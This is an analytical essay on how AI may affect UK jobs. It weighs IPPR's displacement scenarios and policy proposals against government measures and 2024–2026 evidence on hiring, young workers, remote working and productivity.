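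IPPR suggests that shorter hours could share out the remaining work in occupations that receive many displaced workers. It would encourage them through tax incentives or stronger labour law. If 175 people shared the hours of 100 full-time posts, each would work 57 per cent of a full week, or about 21 hours instead of 37. At the same hourly wage, they would also earn 43 per cent less than a full-timer. AI hardly speeds up the work in these occupations, so there is no productivity gain to make up the difference.

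The policy makes more sense in the jobs that AI does speed up. In the worked example, 100 people could produce the same output in 70 per cent of the time. If their week were 30 per cent shorter at the same weekly pay, all of them could keep their jobs, and the employer's output and wage bill wouldn't change. But the employer would save nothing and would have little reason to buy the AI. Splitting the gain between shorter hours and lower costs would be more realistic, but Jung and Srinivasa Desikan don't propose a split.

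If there is still too little work, IPPR would tax the gains from automation, through specific AI taxes or wealth taxes, and widen social security. It notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for a wealth tax in 2021. A tax on AI would have to define AI, which is difficult because firms increasingly buy it as one feature of ordinary software. The owners who profit may also live abroad. IPPR acknowledges only the general trade-off between raising revenue and preserving the incentive to innovate. Taxing profits or capital income, whatever technology produced them, would remove the need to define AI, but owners could still live or move abroad.

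### IPPR's later proposals

In IPPR's *New politics of AI* (2025), Jung argued that faster adoption of AI would probably not be enough to benefit the public, and that government should direct AI towards social goals through "mission-based policies". In April 2026, Powell and Jung developed this idea into what they call "AI directionism". Most of their report is about what AI is for. They found that 85 per cent of AI applications aim at general improvements to business processes and only 15 per cent at specific problems in particular sectors. They propose placing AI engineers in schools, hospitals and councils, buying results such as fewer hospital admissions instead of software licences, and enforcing competition law against large technology companies.

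On jobs, they repeat the 2024 proposals on tax, care and green work, again without specifying rates. They also propose higher taxes on capital income in the longer term, and sovereign AI funds that would hold shares in AI companies for the state. These funds could pay dividends to citizens or support people who lose their jobs. If a fund holds shares in a broad enough range of companies, the government does not need to predict which ones will profit. They acknowledge that augmentation may not benefit workers, who can end up working more intensely for the same pay.

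*Strike while AI is hot*, a May 2026 IPPR report by Joseph Evans, proposes strengthening workers' bargaining power. Employers would have to tell staff how they use AI, and consult or even negotiate with them before introducing it. Unions would gain new bargaining rights, and workers would sit on company boards. A "worker support levy", with automatic enrolment, would pay for training and representation. Each worker would have a digital "portable benefits wallet" to use for union membership, training or legal help, and would keep it when changing jobs.

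Consultation partly solves the problem of telling augmentation from displacement. Office staff usually know whether a new system is helping them or preparing to replace them, and they can bargain over the result without an official having to classify the system. The TUC similarly wants stronger collective bargaining over new technology, as well as support for people who change jobs. But consultation protects only those who already have a job. According to the 2024 report, companies tend to respond to AI by hiring less rather than by dismissing people, and applicants who never get an interview are not consulted.

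Employers would also object to the cost. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, expects the government's existing overhaul of workers' rights to cost businesses more than it adds to productivity, as Ward-Brennan (2026) reported in *Labour workers' rights overhaul to inflict 'negative' hit on economy, OBR says*. That judgement will make further duties on employers harder to pass, even though it isn't about AI.

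### What the government had adopted by late 2026

The Department for Work and Pensions summarised its policy in two written answers to the Labour MP Catherine Fookes, *Employment* (UK Parliament, 16 November 2026) and *Labour Market* (UK Parliament, 30 November 2026). The department saw "little evidence that employers are replacing workers with AI today" but was monitoring AI's effects, including on entry-level jobs.

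Most of the government measures listed provide training. AI Skills Boost offers free courses to every adult and is meant to help 10 million workers gain AI skills by 2030. Another programme, TechFirst, supports more than 400,000 young people. The government is also developing apprenticeships and AI placements through its Jobs Guarantee for young people. The *Budget 2025 factsheet* (2025) includes the guarantee in a £1.5 billion, three-year package that was not specific to AI. The government also expects data centres that receive its help to create jobs and offer paid apprenticeships.

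A £200 million fund launched in June also helps businesses to train staff and adopt AI, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (2026). Four projects in Barnsley share just over £800,000 to teach practical AI skills to care workers, builders and women returning to work, according to the Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders to gain practical AI skills* (2026).

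This differs from the training IPPR had in mind. Courses in using AI may make people more productive in their current jobs. Grant (2026) puts the potential net productivity gain from AI at up to £80 billion by 2035 in *Building an AI-ready workforce*, published by the Learning and Work Institute, and warns that the workforce lacks the skills to achieve it. But a secretary who learns to use AI well is no closer to a job in mental health nursing, and if demand for secretarial work is fixed, her employer will need fewer secretaries.

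Neither written answer mentions augmentation subsidies, ringfencing, shorter hours or a duty to consult workers about AI. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) rejected broad-based tax rises and protected most businesses from increases, which leaves little room for the larger taxes on capital that IPPR favours.

In June 2026 the Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set up the AI Economics Institute to study how AI affects productivity, jobs and incomes. The AI Economics Institute (2026) says in its prospectus that the range of plausible outcomes is wide and that evidence of effects on firms or the whole economy is limited. In October John Healey, the chancellor, gave this work £10 million a year, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and the written answers put the total at £23 million. Koopman (2026), in *Healey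 vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package*, valued the whole package at more than £600 million, so research on AI and the economy received less than 4 per cent of it. The AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, received an additional £120 million.

The new institute's job is to supply evidence, not to run policy, so it is not the coordinating body that Jung and Srinivasa Desikan wanted. An AI taskforce that the government launched in July under the AI minister is closer to what they wanted. Its brief, to drive the overall AI strategy and "unlock the opportunities" for growth, is much broader than protecting or creating jobs.

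## What the evidence since 2024 says about the scenarios

Britain is still some way short of the full adoption that IPPR's scenarios assume, so the data since 2024 can show only which case the early signs resemble. If nothing but AI were changing the economy, the cases would look like this:

| Case | Total employment | Hiring in exposed jobs | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | Falls steeply while GDP stands still | Falls in all of them | Rises |
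| Central | Falls while GDP grows | Falls above 40 per cent exposure, holds steady below it | Rises |
| Best | Holds steady while GDP grows faster | Holds steady | Rises |

Wages are a poor test of whether AI is having the kind of effect IPPR modelled, because IPPR left open in every case whether workers or owners would receive the gains. Output per worker is the best test, because it rises in all three cases. If employers hire fewer people for jobs exposed to AI but output per worker doesn't improve, either something else is holding back hiring or employers are hiring less because they expect savings that AI has yet to deliver.

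### From capability to adoption

The AI agents of 2026 match or exceed what IPPR called integrated AI. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. The tasks are mostly in software and have answers that can be checked, which makes them easier for AI than much office work. They are still far harder than the customer queries in IPPR's Klarna example.

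Adoption has moved more slowly. The Greater London Authority puts it at between 26 and 35 per cent, depending on whether workers or businesses report it, and says it has almost doubled in two years. These figures count any use of AI, so they include a firm whose staff ask a chatbot to tidy their emails, although that is far from integrated AI.

If a third of the worst case for integrated AI had already happened, about 2.6 million jobs would be gone. Official figures instead show employment rising by about 1.6 million between early 2024 and the third quarter of 2026. The survey behind them has been less reliable than usual, but its errors are very unlikely to be large enough to hide such a loss. A third of the central case for "here and now" AI would be about 180,000 jobs, or half a per cent of employment, which is too small a loss to detect in the national total. Looking for the central case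 therefore requires comparing employment in jobs exposed to AI with employment in other jobs.

### Hiring in Britain

The clearest change is in job adverts. Egan's *Generative AI*, a January 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, found that new online adverts in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen by almost 40 per cent since mid-2022, more than twice the fall in the least exposed fifth. Schlicht's *Canaries in the column*, posted on the same blog in August, sorted occupations into thirds using a combination of exposure indices. It found that adverts fell by 15 per cent in the most exposed third, 10 per cent in the middle third and 6 per cent in the least exposed. The two sets of percentages are not comparable, partly because Egan measured from 2022, when vacancies were at their peak.

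Schlicht found the sharpest falls in customer service (23 per cent) and administration (22 per cent), where IPPR had also expected "here and now" AI to have large effects. But neither author claims to have shown that AI caused them. Egan points out that exposed occupations may suffer more when the economy slows. Schlicht lists over-hiring after the pandemic, the energy shock, and increases in the minimum wage and employers' National Insurance as other possible causes, and considers it "premature" to attribute the fall to AI with confidence.

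Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, tried to isolate AI's effect on British firms in a 2025 study, using millions of job adverts and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. He scored each firm's exposure to AI from its staff's occupations and compared high- and low-scoring firms before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The two groups had followed similar paths until then. Afterwards, according to PoliticsHome, highly exposed firms cut employment by 4.5 per cent on average and junior positions by 5.8 per cent. They also became 16 percentage points less likely to advertise new vacancies, as Egan notes.

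These figures compare one group of firms with another, so they don't show that Britain lost 4.5 per cent of its jobs, or even of its exposed jobs. Some of the people that exposed firms didn't hire will have found work elsewhere.

The effects came mostly from high-wage firms and occupations, whereas IPPR's scores for "here and now" AI pointed to medium- and low-paid work. Klein Teeselink doesn't think the study decisively shows either automation or augmentation. In an interview with Singh (2026), *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, he suggested that the firms may be hiring less because they don't know whether they will need people in a few years, not because they have already automated the work. If uncertainty is the reason, hiring could recover once firms know what AI can do for them, or the pause could turn into permanent cuts.

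Surveys of employers differ on how much AI has reduced jobs. In an official business survey that Egan cites, 23 per cent of firms used AI, and 4 per cent of those had reduced their workforce because of it, which is fewer than one in a hundred of all firms. Among firms planning to adopt AI, 7 per cent expected to make cuts. A Morgan Stanley survey found more disruption, according to Digital Watch's *The UK labour market feels a sharper impact from AI use*. British firms that had used AI for at least a year reported an average productivity gain of 11.5 per cent and had cut more roles than they created, which looks like displacement. However, the survey covered only some sectors, including retail, transport and car manufacturing, and early adopters may have had more to gain than the firms that follow them.

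### Remote working as a rival explanation

Jobs that AI can speed up and jobs that people can do from home are both usually done at a computer. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that studies of AI exposure have therefore been picking up the effects of remote working. They used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the UK, the United States, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they ranked occupations by exposure to AI and by exposure to remote working, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77.

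The researchers first tested exposure to AI and exposure to remote working separately. On either measure, by 2025 the junior share of new hires had fallen by about 5 percentage points more in occupations with well above average exposure than in those well below average (two standard deviations apart). When they tested both together, the effect of remote working remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero. As an example of the remote-working effect, they estimate that, relative to carpentry, about one in every 20 new financial analyst hires had switched from a junior to a senior person.

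Their explanation is that juniors who work remotely are harder to supervise and learn more slowly, so employers gain less from hiring them. To check this, they compared firms and regions that had advertised remote work in 2021 and 2022 with similar ones that hadn't. The first group went on to hire a smaller share of juniors. They couldn't test the effect of AI in the same way because they had no equivalent measure of which firms used it. They also studied the balance between junior and senior hires, not the number of jobs, and stress that they haven't ruled out large effects of AI on the labour market.

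British job adverts partly support their argument. Henseke and colleagues found that new postings in exposed occupations fell relative to other occupations after 2022, but the trend had started earlier, and the link disappeared once they allowed for how easily people could do each job from home. After that adjustment, exposed occupations did better than others with seven of the study's nine AI raters, and the average effect was indistinguishable from zero. Egan's post cites an older version of the study, which estimated that adverts in exposed occupations were 5.5 per cent below their previous trend. Klein Teeselink's firm-level results also rely on exposure scores, so they are open to the same objection.

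The pay data are no more conclusive. Henseke's team found that pay in more exposed occupations had fallen by about 2 per cent relative to pay in less exposed ones, but the decline also began before ChatGPT was released.

### Young workers in the United States

The best evidence against a purely remote-working explanation comes from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. Employment in their sample grew by about 6 per cent overall after November 2022, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. They see no sign of economy-wide displacement.

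Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). About half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Firms mainly hired fewer young people, without dismissing many more, and this has barely affected base pay.

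The team also used data on people's requests to the model Claude, which distinguish asking it to do a task from asking for help with one. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where AI use tends to automate work, and was flat or rising where it tends to complement workers. This distinction between automating and complementing is close to IPPR's between displacement and augmentation, but it is based on how people use AI rather than how much of the job is exposed.

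Brynjolfsson and his colleagues adjusted for remote working, partly with data that Lambert and Schindler gave them, and the gap remained. It also widened from 15 to 19 per cent between July 2025 and June 2026, years after the shift to working from home. Yet they don't claim that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller divergence. Their summary of the revised study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

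Both explanations could be partly right. Schlicht suggests that remote working may have started the move away from junior staff by making training more expensive, and that AI gives firms a reason to continue. Under either explanation, IPPR's early warning about entry-level workers looks better founded than the measure it was based on. But the American data show no comparable gap for experienced workers in exposed occupations, and none of IPPR's scenarios shows this difference between junior and experienced workers, because each treats everyone in an occupation alike.

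### Testing the 40 per cent line

IPPR's line makes sense only if the amount of exposure alone predicts what happens to a job. Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey tested this with hundreds of millions of job adverts from 39 countries. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), adverts fell by 6.1 per cent on average in occupations with many exposed tasks, so the amount of exposure matters, but the kind of task exposed matters too.

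If AI takes over the routine parts of a job, the remaining work is more specialised, fewer people can do it, and wages rise. This could happen to a human resources specialist who no longer does paperwork and spends the time on difficult disputes. If AI takes over the expert parts, more people can do the job and wages fall, as may be happening to junior software engineers. Wages in two jobs with 60 per cent exposure can therefore move in opposite directions, but IPPR's rule treats both jobs the same.

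Demand matters as well, and Klein Teeselink calls it one of the most important questions about the future of work. Take the invented job from earlier, in which AI cuts the hours needed for the same output from 100 to 70. Suppose that wages are the only cost and that competition passes the whole saving on to customers, so the price also falls by 30 per cent. The number of workers then depends on the elasticity of demand, meaning how strongly sales respond to price:

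| Elasticity of demand | Workers needed, from 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 84 |
| 1 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 120 |

The worst case assumes an elasticity of 0 for every job, and the best case in effect assumes 1. The central case switches from 1 to 0 when exposure passes 40 per cent, but these studies contain no evidence that demand changes in this way. Klein Teeselink illustrates the last row with the car industry, which employed more people after the assembly line made cars cheap enough for ordinary families.

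### Whether faster tasks become more output

The best case also assumes that time saved on tasks turns into more finished work. Software is a good test because programmers took up AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade others to use it.

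Such bottlenecks weaken the worst case as well as the best. If programmers produced 2.8 times as much with the same effort, an employer who wanted no extra output could cut 64 per cent of them. If they produce only 1.3 times as much, the employer can cut 23 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, because the 180 per cent increase is the top of a range and releases vary in size, but they suggest that estimates based on the speed of separate tasks will overstate both job losses and growth.

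Official forecasters expect AI to bring modest gains to the whole economy at first. In November 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) estimated that AI would add 0.2 percentage points to productivity growth by 2030, according to Resultsense (2025). Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reported that the OBR thought the boost could reach 0.8 points within ten years, with most of the effect in the second half of that period. If the boost rose steadily to 0.2 points in 2030 and 0.8 points in 2035, output per worker would be between 3 and 4 per cent higher than without AI. That is close to the gains in IPPR's central and best cases for "here and now" AI, and well below the 6.3 and 13.4 per cent in those cases for integrated AI.

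Despite the rapid progress of 2026, the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, keeps March's medium-term forecast for growth in total factor productivity (output that extra labour and equipment don't explain). The OBR calls the forecast highly uncertain. Schlicht mentions "tentative signs" of better productivity in industries that report more AI use. So far, hiring has clearly fallen, but there is only faint evidence of the rise in output per worker that all three scenarios require. That combination fits employers who are cautious or short of customers better than it fits any of IPPR's cases.

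### What workers report

In a survey for IPPR's May 2026 report on worker power, 20 per cent of workers said AI had improved their work, 21 per cent said it had made their work worse and 4 per cent said they had lost their job because of it. Half had no say in decisions about AI (IPPR 2026). If 4 per cent of everyone in employment had lost their job because of AI, that would be about 1.4 million people, nearly as many as in the worst case for "here and now" AI. This is hard to believe, because fewer than one firm in a hundred reports having cut staff because of AI.

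How the respondents were recruited may explain the difference. The figures probably come from Organise's *Worker power in the AI era* (2025), which has the same wording and similar results. Organise is a campaigning platform for workers, and it surveyed 2,000 of its users after noticing that more of them were discussing AI. It describes the sample as representative by sector, gender and type of employment, but people who join a campaign about work are likely to have more grievances than others in the same jobs.

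Even with a perfect sample, the survey couldn't measure how many jobs AI has destroyed. People who lose their jobs know the reason their employer gave, but an employer may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Applicants who never hear back don't know whether AI was the reason, so the survey would miss the slowdown in hiring that the other studies describe. The 4 per cent figure also doesn't show how many people have since found other work. Self-reports are more useful for learning how employers introduce AI, because workers know whether anyone consulted them and whether software now sets their schedule.

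### A different projection from similar numbers

The Tony Blair Institute's *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* (2024) came out eight months after IPPR's report and sounds much less alarming. The institute projected that AI would displace between 1 and 3 million jobs in total and raise GDP by between 5 and 14 per cent by 2050, with 11 per cent most likely. It expected the rise in unemployment to peak in the low hundreds of thousands at most, and then to fall back.

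IPPR and the Tony Blair Institute give similar estimates of how much working time AI could save. IPPR's worst case removes 24 per cent of jobs without reducing output, which means that AI saves 24 per cent of working time. The Tony Blair Institute put the saving at 22.9 per cent. Both asked a version of GPT-4 about the tasks in O\*NET, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In its most likely scenario, however, the institute assumed that firms would turn only a quarter of the saved time into job cuts and use the rest to expand. The private-sector saving is equivalent to 6 million workers, so this would mean 1.5 million job cuts. The same assumption would reduce IPPR's 7.9 million job losses to about 2 million.

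The institute based the one-quarter share on other studies and on how firms reacted to falling demand in past recessions. Recessions are a doubtful guide because they reduce customer demand, whereas AI lowers the cost of work. None of the hiring studies described above measures this share, although both projections depend on it.

The institute also spread the job losses over decades and assumed that people who lost their jobs would find others, whereas in IPPR's worst case they never do. In the institute's most likely scenario, 10 per cent of firms use AI effectively by the early 2030s and 90 per cent by 2050, and redundancies peak at about 100,000 a year around 2040. Britain already averaged 450,000 redundancies a year, so the labour market could probably cope.

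This timetable now looks less reliable than the total of 1.5 million redundancies. The institute left out artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's, partly because forecasters gave it only a 12 per cent chance of arriving by 2043. METR's latest results show AI capabilities advancing much faster than that forecast would suggest. If the 1.5 million redundancies came within five years, they would add 300,000 a year to the usual number, and far more people would be looking for new work at once.
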